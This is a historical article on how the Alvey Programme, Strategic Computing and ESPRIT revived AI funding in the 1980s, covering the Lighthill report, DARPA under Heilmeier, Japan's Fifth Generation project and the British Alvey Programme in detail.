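# How 1980s government programmes revived AI funding: Alvey, Strategic Computing and ESPRIT

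## How AI lost its funding in the 1970s and what remained

Between 1982 and 1984, Britain, the United States and the European Community each began to spend heavily on advanced computing, with artificial intelligence (AI) as a high priority. Britain had the Alvey Programme, the US Department of Defense had Strategic Computing, and the Community had ESPRIT. All three came after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build parallel computers for logical inference and knowledge processing. The new spending was a reversal, because in the 1970s the main public funders of AI in Britain and the United States had come to distrust the field. Many popular accounts call those years an AI winter, a period in which funding for and confidence in AI research fall sharply. Most of the people who received the new money had kept working through the 1970s, so this section describes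 what they lost in that decade and what they kept.

### AI around 1980

Most AI researchers of the time wrote symbolic programs, which represented facts as symbols, such as words or logical formulas, and manipulated them according to rules. Their main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 options at every step faces 900 possible two-step plans and 810,000 four-step plans, so a faster computer can plan only slightly further ahead. The most successful remedy was to give the program a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, so that it could ignore most of the options.

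Expert systems came out of that remedy. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. One of the first, DENDRAL, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. A Stanford team began it in 1965 and took almost ten years to build it. Its successor, MYCIN (1972 to 1980), helped doctors diagnose blood infections using rules of the form "if the patient shows these signs, then this organism is a likely cause". MYCIN's designers kept the medical rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied them, so anyone could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject and reuse the engine. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, traces much of the later commercial software for building expert systems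 to the version of MYCIN without its medical rules. But expert systems had no knowledge beyond their rules. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, called them brittle because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

Researchers wrote these programs in unusual languages. Lisp, which McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, became the main language of American AI. It stores information as lists, which suit formulas, plans and sentences better than tables of numbers do. A Lisp program is itself a list, so one program can inspect or rewrite another. Prolog, which researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed in the early 1970s, is the best-known language for logic programming. The programmer writes logical statements and the computer draws inferences from them. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a Prolog system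 can name Carol's grandparent, although nobody has written a procedure for finding grandparents.

Speech and vision were further from practical use. From 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, spent $3 million a year for five years on programs to understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. HARPY, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have passed it, but DARPA had not decided in advance how to run the tests, and some of its managers judged the programme a failure. At IBM in the late 1970s, James and Janet Baker wrote a program that could handle continuous speech with a vocabulary of the same size, but it needed about an hour of mainframe time per sentence. Vision programs of the early 1970s used large amounts of computing just to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes. The British mathematician James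 Lighthill criticised them for this in the report that made him notorious among AI researchers.

### The Lighthill report and its effect in Britain

British academic AI depended on one funder, the Science Research Council (SRC). By 1971 the council was receiving more and more applications from the field, and the two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted money for expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and had no expertise in AI. He spent about two months on the review. The archival notes in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) record 39 days' work and a fee of £491.40.

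Lighthill finished his survey in 1972, and the council published it the next year, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. The first was advanced automation, which aimed to build machines that would read handwriting, assemble products or prove theorems in place of people. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system, to advance biology and psychology. The third, which he placed between the other two, was "building robots". He applied this label broadly, to any program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, including work on hand-eye co-ordination, game playing, conversation about toy blocks and general problem solving.

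He mainly criticised this middle category. He argued that automation and brain modelling had little in common, so the case for treating AI as a single field depended on the work meant to connect them. That work, he said, had disappointed even the people who did it. Methods meant to apply to any problem had failed because of the combinatorial explosion. He thought the field's long-term goal, a general-purpose problem-solving program, was "as remote as ever".

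Lighthill still expected substantial progress in parts of both automation and brain modelling, provided that researchers worked closely with the factories, laboratories or clinics where people would use the results. He credited AI with useful programming languages and praised DENDRAL as an excellent piece of work. He also observed that AI programs succeeded only when their authors built in a large amount of detailed knowledge about the problem, which he saw as bad news because it undercut the hope of general methods. Within ten years, promoters of expert systems were presenting the use of such knowledge as a method, and the programs that did most to restore AI's reputation with funders descended from work he had praised.

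The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, in the first of the published replies, accepted Lighthill's three-way division but disagreed with his verdict. He wrote that the middle category should stand for basic research. Its own aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and he argued that neither automation nor brain modelling could do well for long without it. Donald Michie, who had led the Edinburgh work, defended it and asked for more money and better computers. The other two respondents, Roger Needham and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, largely sided with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins was Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, so the council is unlikely to have seen the replies as a united defence by the field.

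Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the council's ordinary committees, but his report harmed AI by damaging its reputation. The historical overview that now accompanies the report by Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council itself, which lasted almost ten years. AI research continued, but nobody attempted another major effort until a review meeting in September 1982. In *Brain boxes*, the Royal Society's archivist, Bushell (2025), likewise concludes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly because of the report.

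Historians disagree about how much of this Lighthill caused. Agar shows from the archives that the research council gave him a preliminary steer, which suggests the report expressed doubts the funder already had rather than coming as an outside shock. Agar also finds that the report reflects Lighthill's career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", where he argues that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

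That laboratory was in trouble anyway. Bushell describes quarrels over administration and access to computers, the departure of one of its leading scientists in 1970, and a university plan to split the department. In a letter from autumn 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. That same autumn, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, advising the research council on British AI, called for a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had survived but lacked resources. The safest reading is that the report gave an already reluctant funder a public justification for its position. Because Britain had one main source of money for AI, that was enough to hold the field back for years.

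### Heilmeier's tests at DARPA

American AI also depended on a single funder, though a much richer one. DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) had supported AI since 1962, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Officials called these laboratories centres of excellence and funded them year after year, with little formal review and few demands for promised results. The laboratories had less freedom after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use.

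George Heilmeier, the director of DARPA from 1975 to 1977, narrowed its funding much further. An electrical engineer who had developed the liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA, he thought DARPA had drifted into being a civilian science foundation. He read every funding order, which earlier directors had often not done before signing, and expected answers to a fixed set of questions he called his catechism. As he explained in an interview for DARPA (2007), applicants had to state their aim without jargon, describe existing methods and their limits, and explain what their own idea added and why they expected it to work. They also had to say what success would change for national security, what could go wrong, and how much time and money the project needed. Finally, he asked for the project's "midterm and final exams", the tests by which DARPA could judge progress along the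 way and at the end.

The last question was the hard one for AI. A laboratory that studied how machines might reason in general could not easily name a test it would pass in two years. The researchers were also unused to being asked. Heilmeier remembered a visitor telling him that his job was to get them the money, not to ask questions. He cut speech research drastically when it missed its benchmarks, although the benchmarks were in dispute. He favoured work with a visible military user, such as a simulated Navy command centre, and backed the development of Lisp machines, computers designed to run the Lisp programming language efficiently.

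Heilmeier eventually struck a bargain with the AI laboratories. They would work on some near-term military problems, and DARPA would keep paying for basic research. One group worked on identifying Morse code operators from the rhythm of their keying. Another tried to automate the reading of paper traces that Navy specialists used to look for submarines. Heilmeier told DARPA that both projects had been reasonably successful and had given him something useful to show Congress.

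The budget partly supports his account, since basic research did continue, but with a smaller share of the money. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 percent of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. By fiscal year 1980, the split was 42 percent basic and 58 percent applied. Heilmeier also held the office's total budget flat through years of high inflation. If the total had stayed exactly level for the whole decade, the change in shares alone would have cut funding for basic research by 30 percent, before inflation. These figures cover all of IPTO's computing research, including networks, so they don't show how much funding AI alone lost.

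### How deep the American winter was

The leading laboratories lost less funding than the word "winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" as scrutiny grew after 1969, although the laboratories faced more demand for interim reports and tangible results. The council's historians relied on published accounts and interviews with leaders of the AI centres and made little use of the agency's own files, so the finding is their judgement rather than an audit. Still, laboratory heads would have had good reason to remember a deep cut.

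The Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory separate from the university, had committed itself to robotics and built a mobile robot named Shakey, so it suffered when DARPA moved money out of that area. The National Research Council attributes the move partly to the Lighthill report, which prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, doubts that an attack on one British laboratory had much effect on American budgets, given that Congress was already pressing the military to justify its university research. Both explanations can be true, since the department was looking for reasons to cut spending.

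Haigh's main argument concerns the size of the field. In 1973 the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computing society, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after the supposed worst years, it had 3,500, or one in eleven of the society's members. Membership costs little and measures interest rather than grants, and these figures are weak evidence about Britain. But they rule out a general flight from AI in the 1970s. Haigh suggests that the slowdown fell hardest on the elite laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs about the period.

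### What remained in 1980

The elite laboratories nevertheless kept their dominance. At the main international AI conference of 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, six of the nine invited papers came from founders of the field or their former students. Many other universities had a few AI researchers each, a good number of them trained at the large centres. In 1979 American researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Britain had far less AI research, but groups at Edinburgh and Sussex were still at work, and Longuet-Higgins, who had moved to Sussex in 1974, was producing influential methods for computer vision.

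These people also shared tools. A student who knew Lisp could move between American laboratories and be useful within weeks, and DARPA's computer network, the ARPANET, let researchers at different sites exchange programs and messages. With the emptied version of MYCIN, researchers no longer had to build each new expert system from scratch.

There was less evidence that AI could succeed commercially. The best example was XCON, an expert system that John McDermott's team at Carnegie Mellon wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. It worked out which components each customer's order required and how they fitted together, a job that had previously required skilled staff. XCON gave advocates of AI a working product to cite, but an expert systems industry hardly existed yet. Most of the start-ups that sold expert systems appeared from the mid-1980s, after governments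 had started funding AI again.

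## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the alarm it caused

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told foreign researchers and government delegations that Japan intended to build a new kind of computer. Engineers usually counted computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to ever denser chips. MITI's "fifth generation" would also work differently, using many processors at once to draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge. The plan put AI at the centre of a national project eight years after the Lighthill report, and it came from a ministry with a high reputation for industrial planning.

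### The plan, the institute and the money

The announcement followed three years of committee work. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, counted well over a hundred meetings in an account that Kahaner (1993) reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. MITI's earlier computing projects had helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones. This time officials wanted original research and accepted its risks, partly for the sake of prestige. In a 1982 report quoted in Shapiro (1992), the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote that the project was meant to refute the charge that Japan exploited imported knowledge and contributed none of its own.

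The committee proposed a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. It allowed ten years: three for the basic technologies, four for small and medium-sized subsystems, and three for the complete machine.

In April 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, directed the research. Eight large manufacturers lent him staff, according to the *ICL Technical Journal* (1987). The participants' list in ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) also includes people from eight manufacturers at the project's final review: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Sharp and Matsushita. ICOT began with about forty researchers, all under 35 and on loan for three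 years. It never became very large, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the number at around 100 young engineers.

The 1981 plan set a timetable and a target speed, but MITI had to negotiate the money with the Ministry of Finance every year, so any total quoted at the start was only a forecast. According to Furukawa's figures, the project spent about 8 billion yen in the first stage (fiscal years 1982 to 1984), 22 billion in the second, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991, and 3.6 billion in an eleventh year that MITI added for evaluation and improvements. MITI provided the full amount, about 54 billion yen.

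Ishikawa converts the total to $417 million, at 130 yen to the dollar. The yen was much weaker in the early 1980s, at about 240 to the dollar, so the first stage cost only about $33 million at the time. As the final stage began, Tech Monitor reported that MITI would provide about $240 million for it, but MITI spent roughly $190 million at Ishikawa's rate, even with the extra year.

### The technical bet

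The project rested on a chain of four ideas: write programs in logic, run many inferences in parallel, build special hardware to do it, and use the resulting speed to process knowledge. The family from the earlier Prolog example is enough to show what an inference is. In Prolog, the program looks like this:

    parent(ann, bob).
    parent(bob, carol).
    grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

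The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, in which ":-" means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and". Suppose someone asks whose grandparent Ann is. The system matches the question to the rule and replaces it with two smaller questions: who is Ann's child, and who is that person's child? It matches the first to the fact that Bob is Ann's child and the second to the fact that Carol is Bob's child, and answers "Carol". Each of these three matches counts as one logical inference.

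The British computer scientist David Warren recalled that the best Prolog systems managed about 40,000 inferences per second when MITI announced the project (Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*). They could answer the question about Ann some 13,000 times a second. Even the lower end of MITI's target was 2,500 times faster.

The unit measures how quickly a machine takes small steps, not whether those steps are useful. Extra speed also does little to overcome the combinatorial explosion. With 30 options at every step, a machine 2,500 times faster can search just over two steps further ahead in the same time. The planners needed to give the machine good knowledge as well as speed.

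The Fifth Generation researchers hoped to gain speed from parallel processing. A conventional computer carries out one instruction after another, but a logic program states what is true and leaves the order of work largely open. To find the grandchildren of Ann, who has three children, three processors could each look for the children of one of them at the same time. In principle, the system could find these independent questions and share them out without the programmer having to plan it.

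ICOT started with the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a logic programming workstation that performed one inference at a time and gave the researchers something to develop software on. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, written in 1984, reports an initial target of 30,000 inferences per second for the sequential machine, about what existing Prolog systems could do. The Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs) were to provide the large increase in speed.

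The planners' most ambitious goal was for computers to apply expert knowledge and for people to deal with them through speech, writing and pictures. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired ICOT's main committee, wrote that in these systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being".

John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, thought some layers of this plan were much harder than others. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) for the American magazine *Reason*, he called parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would build them. He was much less hopeful about knowledge processing, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He also doubted that the problem suited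 engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

### Why foreigners took it seriously

Japanese companies had recently won large shares of the world markets for cars, memory chips and consumer electronics, often from American and European firms that had thought themselves safe. Gaines, a computer scientist then working in Canada, wrote that this record made Japan's high-technology plans credible. By his account, Japan shocked Western computer scientists by giving AI a status it did not yet have in their own countries.

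Gaines also saw a commercial reason for the choice. Chip factories would soon make more computing power than professional users could use, and only consumers could buy the rest. Most consumers could not use a computer that required technical skill, so the industry needed machines that understood speech and ordinary language. This was Gaines's own reconstruction of MITI's reasoning, but it explains why a country strong in chips might spend money on AI.

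*Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) reviews MITI's record in software, which was much weaker than its record in chips. In the late 1970s the ministry had sponsored a joint project that improved several firms' ability to design and make advanced chips, but most of its joint software projects had failed. One, which began in 1966, assigned 200 engineers to create a common programming language for incompatible computers, and they never produced it. Another spent 7.5 billion yen over five years, mostly on tools for a little-used language and a way of working that was becoming outdated. A project on pattern recognition did better and led to machines that read postal addresses. Japan's success in memory chips was the wrong precedent for judging the Fifth Generation because so much of the project depended on software.

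Many people also confused the Fifth Generation with an eight-year programme that MITI had started in January 1982 to build a very fast computer for numerical calculation, a direct competitor to American supercomputers. Briefing slides from the CIA's files (CIA, 1983), which bear the name of Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, put the supercomputer programme's funding at $200 million and listed the Fifth Generation alongside it as another national project. Gaines complained that much of the press coverage had merged the two. The confusion made the Fifth Generation, a research plan with much vaguer aims, look like a specific threat to an established American industry.

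The best-known statement of the alarm was the 1983 book *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum led the Stanford group behind DENDRAL and MYCIN and had extensive contacts in Japan. The book argued that "knowledge engineering", the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organised effort of its own. The pair's tone could be martial, and *The fifth generation*, a magazine piece (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), began with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and its use by Mao and the Japanese navy.

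McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would grow in importance, but thought the alarm overdone, since forty engineers were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He wrote that journalists had tired of the energy crisis and wanted something new to worry about, and that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur their own governments. He wanted funders to choose among proposals that researchers had thought of themselves. His own kind of basic research had done best under that arrangement, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

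Other specialists were calm about it from early on. *A view of the fifth generation and its impact* (Warren, 1982), a personal assessment in AI Magazine, already discussed reactions to the project as well as the project itself. Ten years later, Warren described the original plan as broad and fuzzy, with some apparently grandiose objectives, and said the hype had hidden Fuchi's clearer idea of using logic programming to connect parallel machines with knowledge processing. The British philosopher and AI researcher Margaret Boden expected solid progress in several areas of AI over the next decade, and wrote in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Boden, 1983) that this did not depend on the Japanese project succeeding. Fuchi himself did not promise quick results. When the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) asked about spin-offs, he replied that a country did not need a national project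 for short-term benefits, because companies could pursue those themselves.

### What the project had achieved by 1992

ICOT met the lower end of its speed target. By 1992 it had five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. Feigenbaum and colleagues later put the machines' performance at 150 million inferences per second (Feigenbaum). According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the project reached the 1,000 processors originally proposed only as a total across several machines. Warren cautioned that an inference on these machines did somewhat less work than one in Prolog, but still judged the increase in speed to be more than a thousandfold.

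ICOT's engineers also wrote a complete operating system for the parallel machines in a logic language. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel put it at about 133,000 lines in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). ICOT reported that its theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, close to the ideal 256-fold speedup. The American computer scientist Ross Overbeek, who had not expected much from this part of the work, noted in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that the team had built a system that proved an open theorem.

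The hope that logic would make parallel programming easy had largely gone. Prolog was poorly suited to running many tasks at once, so ICOT designed another language, KL1. When several rules might answer a question, Prolog tries one and goes back to the others if it fails. KL1 tests a condition attached to each rule, commits to one rule that passes, and drops the rest. This reduces the bookkeeping for the processors, but the programmer loses Prolog's built-in search and has to write the parallelism into the program. Warren, who was developing a rival system that found the parallelism automatically, thought this made KL1 unsuitable for most users. The limitation was real, though, and it affected the link between the first two ideas in ICOT's chain.

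The special hardware was also losing its advantage. Ordinary commercial processors already matched the PSI workstations, and Warren thought commercial parallel computers might come close to the PIMs if someone moved ICOT's software to them. Because the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, few people elsewhere could use it.

Knowledge processing fell furthest short. ICOT built only demonstration programs for legal reasoning, genetics and language. Feigenbaum, who had warned America about the project in 1983, concluded with his colleagues that the manufacturers became disenchanted because the project had not produced a stream of applications that their customers found effective and had relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar institute for three European computer companies, said in *Report on FGCS Project* (Gallaire) that he had never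 believed in large parts of the grand plan but had expected some actual use by the end. Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he considered it too early to judge basic research that way.

Most of the assessments came from people sympathetic to the project. In June 1992 ICOT invited ten foreign scientists to evaluate it in front of MITI officials. Shapiro, one of the ten, joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise ICOT and ask for its extension. Many of the speakers had built their careers on the same technology, and some hoped to work with ICOT or its successor, so their praise is weaker evidence than their criticism. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had shown that its approach was practical, but not that it was better than others.

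Newspapers were harsher. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described a $400 million effort "fizzling to a close". Fuchi complained to the paper that people who had once called the project reckless now blamed it for missing such grand goals. Bibel thought the public had mistaken the vision in the first report for a list of targets. That excuses some of the missed goals, but MITI had encouraged the mistake. In its plan for the final stage, as Tech Monitor described it, MITI still promised a machine that could interpret human speech.

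The *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992), by Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT, described how the project benefited its engineers. They worked with engineers from rival companies, built contacts with universities and foreign colleagues, and earned an unusually large number of doctorates. Tick called these opinions unsubstantiated, but the newspaper story also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

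### The effect on foreign governments

The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven, who attended the 1981 conference and later worked briefly at ICOT, thought the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven), written in June 1992, he recalled that European companies and universities had previously worked together very little, even within one country. The government delegations left Tokyo believing that Japan organised industrial research better than their own countries did and might come to lead the world in computers. Pre-competitive research, which is far enough from products for rival firms to do it together, then became the standard form of government programme, and he named Alvey and ESPRIT as results.

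Treleaven advised the European Commission on industrial policy, so he was partly praising a system he had helped to run. But Warren and Bibel also linked Alvey to the Japanese project, and Warren put "threat" in quotation marks. In the United States, more than 20 companies joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. By 1987, it was far larger than ICOT, according to the ICL Technical Journal. DARPA officials also used the Japanese project to argue for money.

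ICOT worked mainly on machines that made one inference at a time during its first stage, which ended in fiscal year 1984, and turned to parallel systems only in the second. Alvey, Strategic Computing and ESPRIT had all begun by then, so the governments behind them could not have been responding to Japanese results.

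## The Alvey Programme in Britain

Britain sent six observers to the Tokyo conference of October 1981: a civil servant from the Department of Industry, a researcher from the banking industry, a defence scientist and three professors. One professor, Roger Needham of Cambridge, had largely sided with Lighthill in 1973. On their return, the observers told colleagues that the Japanese were very serious. Eighteen months later the government approved the Alvey Programme, a five-year research effort costing about £350 million, with AI as one of its four main technical areas.

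### From Tokyo to the Alvey committee

The Japanese announcement helped two British campaigns that were already under way. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) traces both through 61 interviews with officials, industrialists, academics and others.

One campaign sought to protect funding for microchip research. In September 1981 the engineering board of the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC, formerly the SRC) planned to cut its spending on microelectronics research by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at one of its laboratories, wanted to stop the cut. They decided to propose a national programme so large that the council would need more money.

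In the other campaign, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College, a pioneer of logic programming, had been lobbying Clarke's committee for a special AI programme. Clarke met them in August 1981 to discuss it.

The campaigns merged after Tokyo. On 4 January 1982 about twenty people, including all six observers, began a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford. They recommended that Britain spend £250 million over five years on a programme with a single focus, intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), a new name for AI. The programme would also fund chips and software, but mainly because AI needed them. At the end of the month the Department of Industry presented the plan to company directors at a London hotel. The directors asked for a committee of inquiry, and several suggested John Alvey of British Telecom as its chairman. They knew him from the Ministry of Defence,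 where he had dealt with its suppliers.

Most of Keliher's witnesses spoke anonymously, and many had a stake in how people remembered the programme. But the planned cut and the meeting about AI both came before the Tokyo conference, so the Fifth Generation project cannot have been the only cause. Ostler (1990) reached a similar view in *The Alvey Programme*, his review of a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. He thought their account showed that Alvey was more than a panic reaction to Tokyo.

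### The committee's report

The Alvey committee first met in April 1982. Six of its twelve members came from computing, electronics or telecommunications companies. It had no university member until Needham joined just after the first meeting.

The committee chose four technical areas. The first was very large scale integration (VLSI), which meant making chips with many thousands of transistors. The second, software engineering, aimed to make programming as dependable as other kinds of engineering. The third, the "man-machine interface", covered speech, image processing, displays and ease of use. The fourth was intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS). The committee described such a system as one that "uses inference to apply knowledge to perform a task", a definition that fits expert systems and logic programming well.

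AI was no longer the focus of the plan. At Abingdon, IKBS research and demonstration projects would have received £60 million out of £250 million. The committee proposed £26 million for IKBS out of £352 million, or about 7 per cent, with a separate £58 million for demonstrations that drew on the whole programme. Keliher attributed the change to the committee's membership. Chip makers and software companies argued over whose field mattered more, and the committee settled the dispute by giving both larger sums. AI had few advocates in industry, and some of the most powerful people involved opposed giving it priority.

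The committee sent its report to Baker, the minister for information technology, in September 1982. It asked for a ten-year programme in IKBS because the research was difficult, but costed only the first five years. The committee was vague about what the research should achieve, and its first objective for IKBS was to promote research in all aspects of the subject.

In the same month, SERC held the review meeting that ended the long lull in British AI after the Lighthill report, but preparations had begun earlier. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped draft the Alvey proposals, dated the council's first plans for long-term research to May 1982 in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (1984).

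While ministers considered the Alvey report, SERC and the Department of Industry set up a study group to turn these plans into a detailed strategy. John Taylor, a defence scientist, chaired it, and most of the other members Keliher names were academics, among them Kowalski and Sparck Jones. The group worked for six months and published the strategy in August 1983, two months after the programme opened its offices. The man-machine interface had no strategy until August 1984. Although AI had a weak position on the Alvey committee, its researchers were among the first to have a strategy ready for funding.

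### How the cabinet came to approve it

Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to intervene less in industry, and the committee was asking it to put hundreds of millions of pounds into research by some of the country's largest electronics companies. Officials around the prime minister felt unable to judge the technical content. They asked why the government should support computing rather than biotechnology, and whether British companies could co-operate as Japanese ones did. The Treasury applied what one official called the "Red Jelly Test". Its staff replaced the name of the technology in a proposal with "red jelly", and if the argument read just as well, they concluded that the department had not made a case for that particular technology.

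Thatcher also wanted to know whether companies would commit themselves. An industrialist told Keliher that Thatcher had telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask whether he would lend staff. Luke Georghiou of Manchester University, who later helped evaluate the programme, repeats a similar story about Weinstock's influence, but only as an allegation.

The main dispute was over how much of industry's costs the government should pay. The committee had proposed 90 per cent for research whose results would be widely shared and 50 per cent for other industrial work, which would have made the government's share of the whole programme about two-thirds. Ministers objected that a company paying only a tenth of the bill would have little reason to control its spending. The Treasury was ready to accept about 60 per cent overall. According to one official, Thatcher then said "fifty or nothing",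 and ministers settled on half for every company.

This decision moved about £50 million of the cost from the government to industry. It also kept out many small software companies, which could not afford their half. Keliher thought it weakened the government's control as well, because a company that pays half the cost of a project can more easily refuse to change it.

In February 1983 Kenneth Baker told the House of Commons that the decision was taking time because the investment would shape a large part of the industry's research (Hansard, 1983). The Department of Industry hoped to get the programme into the March budget, perhaps with extra money, but Thatcher turned to how it would be managed, and the budget did not mention it. Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced approval on 28 April. He stressed that the industry had asked for the inquiry because it feared foreign competition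 (Hansard, 1983).

### Rules, staff and money

The government promised £200 million over five years and expected industry to add £150 million. Of the public money, £110 million was to come from the Department of Industry and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence. The other £50 million went to universities through the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), and much of it was taken from other sciences' budgets. The board that divided public money among the research councils cut other fields, including agricultural research on new varieties of raspberry, and SERC reduced its spending on astronomy and high-energy physics.

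Oakley, who had been SERC's chief official, opened the Alvey directorate in London on 1 June 1983. Thatcher had wanted only a handful of staff, but he persuaded the three government bodies to each lend him about ten people. Thomas directed IKBS. GEC, the computer maker ICL, the electronics company Plessey and the software company Logica each lent a director for another part of the programme. These directors could approve grants of up to £250,000, sometimes for projects involving their own employers. The full board of directors considered contentious cases. Keliher did not accuse anyone of impropriety.

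A company normally had to find partners, usually other companies and at least one university department. The programme paid half of each company's costs and all of the university's research costs. The partners had to agree who would own the results and who could use them. In most of the programme the directorate held back payment until they had signed this agreement, which could take months, so it agreed to backdate the funding. Officials discussed drafts with applicants and suggested new partners, and most of the proposals that reached the final stage succeeded. Within 21 months the officials had committed 90 per cent of the government's money. 115 companies took part in 198 projects, and many other projects involved only universities.

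Keliher's figures show how the plan changed between the Abingdon workshop and June 1987, by which time the government had committed almost all of its money for the programme. The figures are in millions of pounds and include industry's share.

| Area | Abingdon plan, January 1982 | Alvey report, September 1982 | Estimated expenditure to June 1987 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VLSI and chip design tools | 110 | 115 | 132 |
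| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 |
| Large demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| IKBS | 30 | 26 | 51 |
| Communications and infrastructure | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Education | – | 20 | – |
| Other, including management | 37 | – | – |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 |

The last column is uncertain because nobody had measured what companies spent. Keliher assumed that they matched their grants exactly. The figures for the government's own spending are more certain. By June 1987 it had put about £33 million into IKBS, or 16 per cent of its £202 million.

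About half of that £33 million went on new computer designs rather than AI programs. These included Flagship, the programme's most expensive project at £16 million, on which ICL and Plessey worked with Imperial College and Manchester University. Georghiou describes the design work as effectively a separate programme that happened to be in the IKBS division. Excluding it, AI received about 8 per cent of the government's money, close to the share the committee had first proposed.

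### An AI project from proposal to demonstration

The best-known attempt to put IKBS to public use was an adviser on social security benefits. Clarke, who had become Oakley's deputy, invited large companies to propose projects that would combine several of the programme's technologies and could open new markets in five to seven years. He received 22 proposals. The directorate put seven through feasibility studies and chose four, including the benefits adviser from ICL and Logica.

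Their partners were Imperial College, the universities of Surrey and Lancaster, and the Department of Health and Social Security, which ran the benefits system. The team planned to put the department's rules and working practices into a set of linked knowledge bases. The subject suited an expert system because officials had already written down many of the rules, whereas the builders of MYCIN had to get theirs from medical specialists. The project had a budget of £7 million over five years. Alvey provided half, from its fund for large demonstrations rather than its IKBS budget.

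In July 1987, four years after the programme began, the team showed part of the system in Oxford. It was the programme's leading example of applied AI, but it was still an incomplete prototype. The team's leader, Charlie Foreman, hoped that people would one day use machines in libraries and large supermarkets to find out what they could claim. The department's staff saw the system as a threat to their jobs.

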